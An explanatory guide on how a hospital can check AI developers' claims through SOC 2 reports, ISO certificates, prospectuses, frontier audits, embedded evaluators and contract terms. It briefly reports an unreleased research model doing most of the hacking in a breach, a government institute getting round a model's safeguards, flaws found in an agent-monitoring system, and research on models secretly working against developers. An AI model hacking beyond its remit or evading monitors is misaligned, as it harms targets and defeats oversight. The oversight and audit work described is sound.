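Most large software suppliers can show a customer a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how the company protects data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the criteria. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity". It also chooses which of its products the report covers. "Processing integrity" refers to whether a system handles data completely and accurately, not to honesty.

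Two of the security criteria come close to addressing leaders' character. CC1.1 requires the company to demonstrate a commitment to integrity and ethical values, and CC1.2 requires its directors to be independent of management and to oversee the company's controls.

An auditor can't observe a commitment, so she tests procedures that ought to follow from one. She might read the code of conduct and check whether a sample of 25 of the year's new employees signed it. If only 22 did, she lists three exceptions and decides whether they are serious enough to affect her opinion. She might also read the board committees' rules and the minutes of their meetings.

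A chief executive who lies to his directors can pass all of these tests. He signs the code, the board meets on schedule, and the minutes accurately record his false statements. A pass shows only that the procedures exist, which is all the auditor claims.

The report can still be very useful on narrower questions. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on a single day. For a Type 2 report, the auditor tests whether those controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The hospital should ask for a Type 2 report that includes the confidentiality criteria, which cover the disposal of confidential information. The auditor may have checked the records for a sample of deletions, which would be better evidence about how the company handles patient notes than anything a manager could learn by meeting the chief executive. The hospital should also read the list of exceptions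 and check whether the report leaves out the cloud company that stores the notes, as many do.

The developer pays for the report and gives copies to customers who agree to keep it confidential. Even a small hospital can usually get one, since the report already exists.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for managing AI inside an organisation. A company that follows it needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, regular assessments of the risks of its systems, and a way to correct problems. Its top managers must also show that they support these measures. A certification firm audits the company, issues a certificate for three years and makes smaller checks every year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

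The certificate covers how the company manages AI, not any particular model. A developer could hold one and sell an assistant that sometimes omits allergy warnings, as long as it had a sound process for finding and fixing such faults. The developer pays for certification too, and usually only the certificate is public. The hospital can ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists which of the standard's 38 controls the company uses and explains why it leaves out the rest.

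### Why a prospectus is better evidence than a blog post

Under section 11 of the US Securities Act, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the documents for a public share sale without proving that anybody lied. The company has almost no defence if the statement was materially wrong. For most statements, its directors and the banks selling the shares can avoid liability only by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. So before the sale, several sets of lawyers go through the draft and ask for evidence.

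A company doesn't have to have its blog posts checked by anyone outside it. Investors in a listed company can sue over a false post, but they have to prove that somebody meant to mislead them or was reckless.

The law also requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify its regular financial reports. This includes certifying that they have told the auditors about any fraud involving management, however small.

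But only investors can sue over a prospectus under section 11, and only over facts that matter to investors, so a false claim about how one product deletes data might be too small to count. Lawyers also often include sentences such as "we may be unable to prevent misuse", which can hardly turn out to be false. For a customer, the problems a company admits are often the most useful part. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus discusses data-retention issues with its Fable model, and a hospital should read that passage before sending the company any patient notes. If a marketing page describes the same practice differently, the hospital should believe the prospectus and ask the company to explain the difference.

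### How deep an audit of a frontier developer could go

SOC 2 reports, certificates and prospectuses contain little about safety tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders with deep access to private information check developers' safety and security claims. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of one product can miss a riskier model that only staff use. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face supports this, since an unreleased research model did most of the hacking.

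The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs.

| | Length | What auditors can see | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some private documents about it | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Internal records of decisions, samples of logs, and staff in several departments | Long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
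| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, and offices and staff at short notice | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value, so they may catch a careless company but not a dishonest one. AAL-2 auditors can compare what managers did with what the company's policy required, so they can see some of the leaders' conduct. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. No customer can currently get an audit that would rule out deliberate deception by a developer.

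Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that review developers, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to more auditing, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. Developers worry more about letting outsiders see their secrets.

### What outside reviewers have published

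METR, the research nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face breach, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026 it judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's conclusion about the risks of AI systems that do AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing.

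Anthropic deserves some credit for letting outsiders examine its reasoning and publish an unflattering verdict. METR found a poor argument, which is different from finding a false statement. The review is also evidence that METR is willing to criticise a company it depends on for access. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers have given it access and free use of their models. It can afford to work unpaid because, according to its *Updates* page, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

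The public learned much less from other reviews. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

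Even a government can struggle to verify a developer's claims. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Buyers would most like to compare developers, but METR avoided inviting comparisons in a pilot with several companies early in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose. A reader's comment pointed to a footnote acknowledging that companies could leave the pilot silently at any time. If so, customers can't tell whether a missing company never joined or dropped out when the questions became awkward.

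### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

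Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly. This seems strong by the standards of the field.

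However, METR isn't allowed to see customer data. That is a sensible protection for patients, but it also means METR can't tell a hospital whether Anthropic deleted the hospital's notes.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the business they assess. But Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, to do some of the evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

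OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

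These agreements fall short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo can interview. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI has to be involved before they have a substantive conversation. That might well deter an engineer who wanted to report that an executive had misstated a test result.

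Apollo negotiated some useful protections. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and a pattern of refusals would be informative.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes from such limits that the programme isn't independent. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn also see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance, but at least one of them had watched assessors negotiate over access. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to more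 staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments. This is the most important gap for a customer, since all four could be excellent without examining the integrity of OpenAI's leaders.

### The White House accord and the states

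Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models, to have an internal team check the monitoring, and to hire "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their further promise to designate an independent board committee, which would receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditors and make sure the company fixes any problems.

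The committee could be the accord's most useful part, because an auditor could give directors bad news without going through the chief executive. At Meta, though, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the directors.

The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can choose its own reviewer, and none of the four commitments gives customers a copy of the results. The auditors are to check controls on models, so executives' honesty is in scope only if a false report about those controls comes to light.

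State law could make audits harder to avoid, because a developer can't cancel a compulsory audit when the questions become awkward. California legislators removed a requirement for annual outside audits from SB 53 before passing it, but Illinois's law on frontier developers requires audits. If the auditor only checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, though, a company with an undemanding framework will pass easily. Under California's Assembly Bill 1405, AI auditors enrol on a public register, and people can report an auditor's misconduct. The register would help a hospital identify an auditor and find out where to complain, but enrolment doesn't certify the quality of the auditor's work.

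| | Who pays? | Who sees the result? | Is leaders' conduct in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The developer | Customers who agree to confidentiality | Only through procedures, such as signing a code |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The developer | The public sees the certificate | Only top managers' support for the system |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's own funders | The public, with narrow redactions | Partly, where METR compares claims with practice |
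| OpenAI's four assessors | METR takes no payment. The others' terms are unclear. | OpenAI, and the public after redactions | No |
| Auditors under the accord | Presumably each company | The board committee | Not directly |

### Contract terms that reduce the need for trust

A customer can also reduce how much depends on the developer's honesty. The simplest way is to send less data. The hospital can remove names and addresses from notes before they leave its computers. It can also ask for a "zero retention" setting, under which the developer doesn't normally store the text after answering. Another option is to run a model inside the hospital's own cloud account or, if the developer publishes the model, on its own machines. If it uses its own machines, the hospital can delete the notes itself instead of relying on someone else's assurance that they were deleted.

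The contract should forbid the developer from training on patient notes and set a date for deleting the data the customer does send. It should also require the developer to report an incident within, say, 72 hours of anyone at the company discovering it, even if the investigation isn't finished. A deadline that runs from the end of the investigation would permit a delay like OpenAI's in telling Australia about the Medicare portal.

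The developer should promise to keep a fixed version of the model available and to give perhaps 90 days' notice before withdrawing it. The hospital can check for unannounced changes by running the same 300 old records through the assistant every month. If no allergy warning is missing, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the assistant omits fewer than one in 100 on records like those (the rule of thumb for this upper limit is three divided by the number of cases). In a group that each year sends 50,000 letters needing a warning, up to 500 could still lack one, so doctors have to keep reading the letters.

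Few developers will let a hospital's staff inspect their systems. A realistic audit right would give the hospital each new SOC 2 report and written answers, signed by a senior officer, to reasonable questions.

The right to leave is of little use to a hospital that has no other supplier to move to. The hospital needs a termination clause with no penalty, help with the move, and a second supplier whose assistant its staff have already tested. The two suppliers should use different data centres, because otherwise one failure could stop both.

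Small buyers can rarely negotiate any of this, and most will get the developer's standard terms, though hospitals that buy through a purchasing group may get better ones. The law also provides some protections. An American hospital may not send identifiable patient data to a supplier that refuses to sign a "business associate agreement", which limits how the supplier can use the data and requires it to report a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery. European data-protection law requires suppliers to let customers audit them, although many offer an accountant's report instead.

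### A hospital group chooses between two developers

Suppose the hospital group has tested two assistants for discharge letters and found them equally accurate. The developers, both invented, are Larkfield and Pennant.

Larkfield is a listed company whose founder is chief executive and holds most of the votes. It states in its prospectus that it doesn't train models on business customers' data. It has a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering confidentiality, in which the auditor found two late deletions among the 40 she sampled. In March its executives told customers about a data leak four days after discovering it, before anyone outside the company knew. No outsider has reviewed its safety tests.

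Pennant is a private public benefit corporation, and an independent trust elects most of its directors. It has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but only a Type 1 SOC 2 report. It promises in a blog post to delete customers' data after thirty days. Reviewers working in the style of METR, unpaid and free to publish, found that Pennant had run its safety tests as described but thought its conclusions were too optimistic. A former employee has told a newspaper that Pennant's chief executive hid a failed test from the directors. The chief executive denies this.

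The hospital group lists what it would have to take on trust with either company and looks for a check on each item.

| What the hospital relies on | Available check | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of notes | Send less data, and read an auditor's tests of deletion | Deletions outside the auditor's sample |
| No training on notes | A contract ban, plus a few invented patients whom staff later ask new models about | Training that leaves no visible trace |
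| Notice of model changes | A fixed version and the monthly test | Rare faults |
| Notice of incidents | A 72-hour clause, and the dates of past disclosures | Incidents that nobody outside discovers |
| Honest safety claims | Outside reviews, and a few attacks that hospital staff can repeat | Whatever the reviewers couldn't see |
| Continued service | A tested second supplier | A failure that affects both suppliers |

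The hospital puts the invented patients only in text it sends to the assistant, never in its real records. If a later model reproduces their made-up details, the developer may have trained on that text and owes the hospital an explanation. If it doesn't, the hospital has learned little, because models memorise only part of what they train on.

Next, the hospital grades the evidence by how independent the source is, how hard the evidence would be to fake, and what legal consequences someone would face for faking it.

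| Evidence | Independence | Cost of faking | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's prospectus | Low, though outside lawyers checked it | High | High |
| Larkfield's SOC 2 report | Medium, because Larkfield paid | High, since it would need false records | Medium |
| Larkfield's early notice of its leak | Low | High, because the admission hurt the company | Medium |
| Pennant's outside review | High, within the access Pennant gave | Medium | Low |
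| Pennant's ISO certificate | Medium, because Pennant paid | Medium | Low |
| Pennant's blog post | Low | Low | Low to medium |
| The former employee's accusation | Unclear until the hospital knows why he left | Low unless he has documents | Medium, since Pennant's chief executive could sue |

The two late deletions are 5% of the sample, which is a reason to ask Larkfield for an explanation. They also show that the auditor looked and reported what she found. The hospital should send Pennant the accusation and ask for a written reply, but an unsupported claim and a denial won't establish whether the accusation is true.

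The hospital would reasonably choose Larkfield for one year, with Pennant as the second supplier. It mostly needs a company that will delete notes and report leaks, and its evidence on those points favours Larkfield, although Pennant has the better board structure and safety review. A bank that planned to let AI agents operate its computer systems might reasonably choose Pennant on the same evidence, because the safety tests would matter more to it.

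The hospital also writes down which events would make it reconsider before the year is over:

- Larkfield's next SOC 2 report is late, or the auditor finds serious failures.
- A court or regulator finds that Larkfield misled customers.
- The hospital learns that Larkfield knew of an incident for more than 72 hours without reporting it.
- Larkfield quietly weakens a promise on its website.
- The auditor, several directors or the head of security leave without a convincing explanation.
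- The monthly test shows missing warnings.

One named manager should watch for these, because otherwise everyone will assume that somebody else is doing it.

The hospital can conclude from this evidence that Larkfield deleted on time most of the data an auditor sampled, that its executives were open about at least one embarrassing leak, and that they would face serious legal trouble if the prospectus were false. It can also conclude that the contract and the second supplier limit the damage if it has misjudged the company. The evidence does not establish that Larkfield's founder is honest or that Pennant's chief executive is a liar, or show what either of them would do if telling customers the truth could ruin the company.
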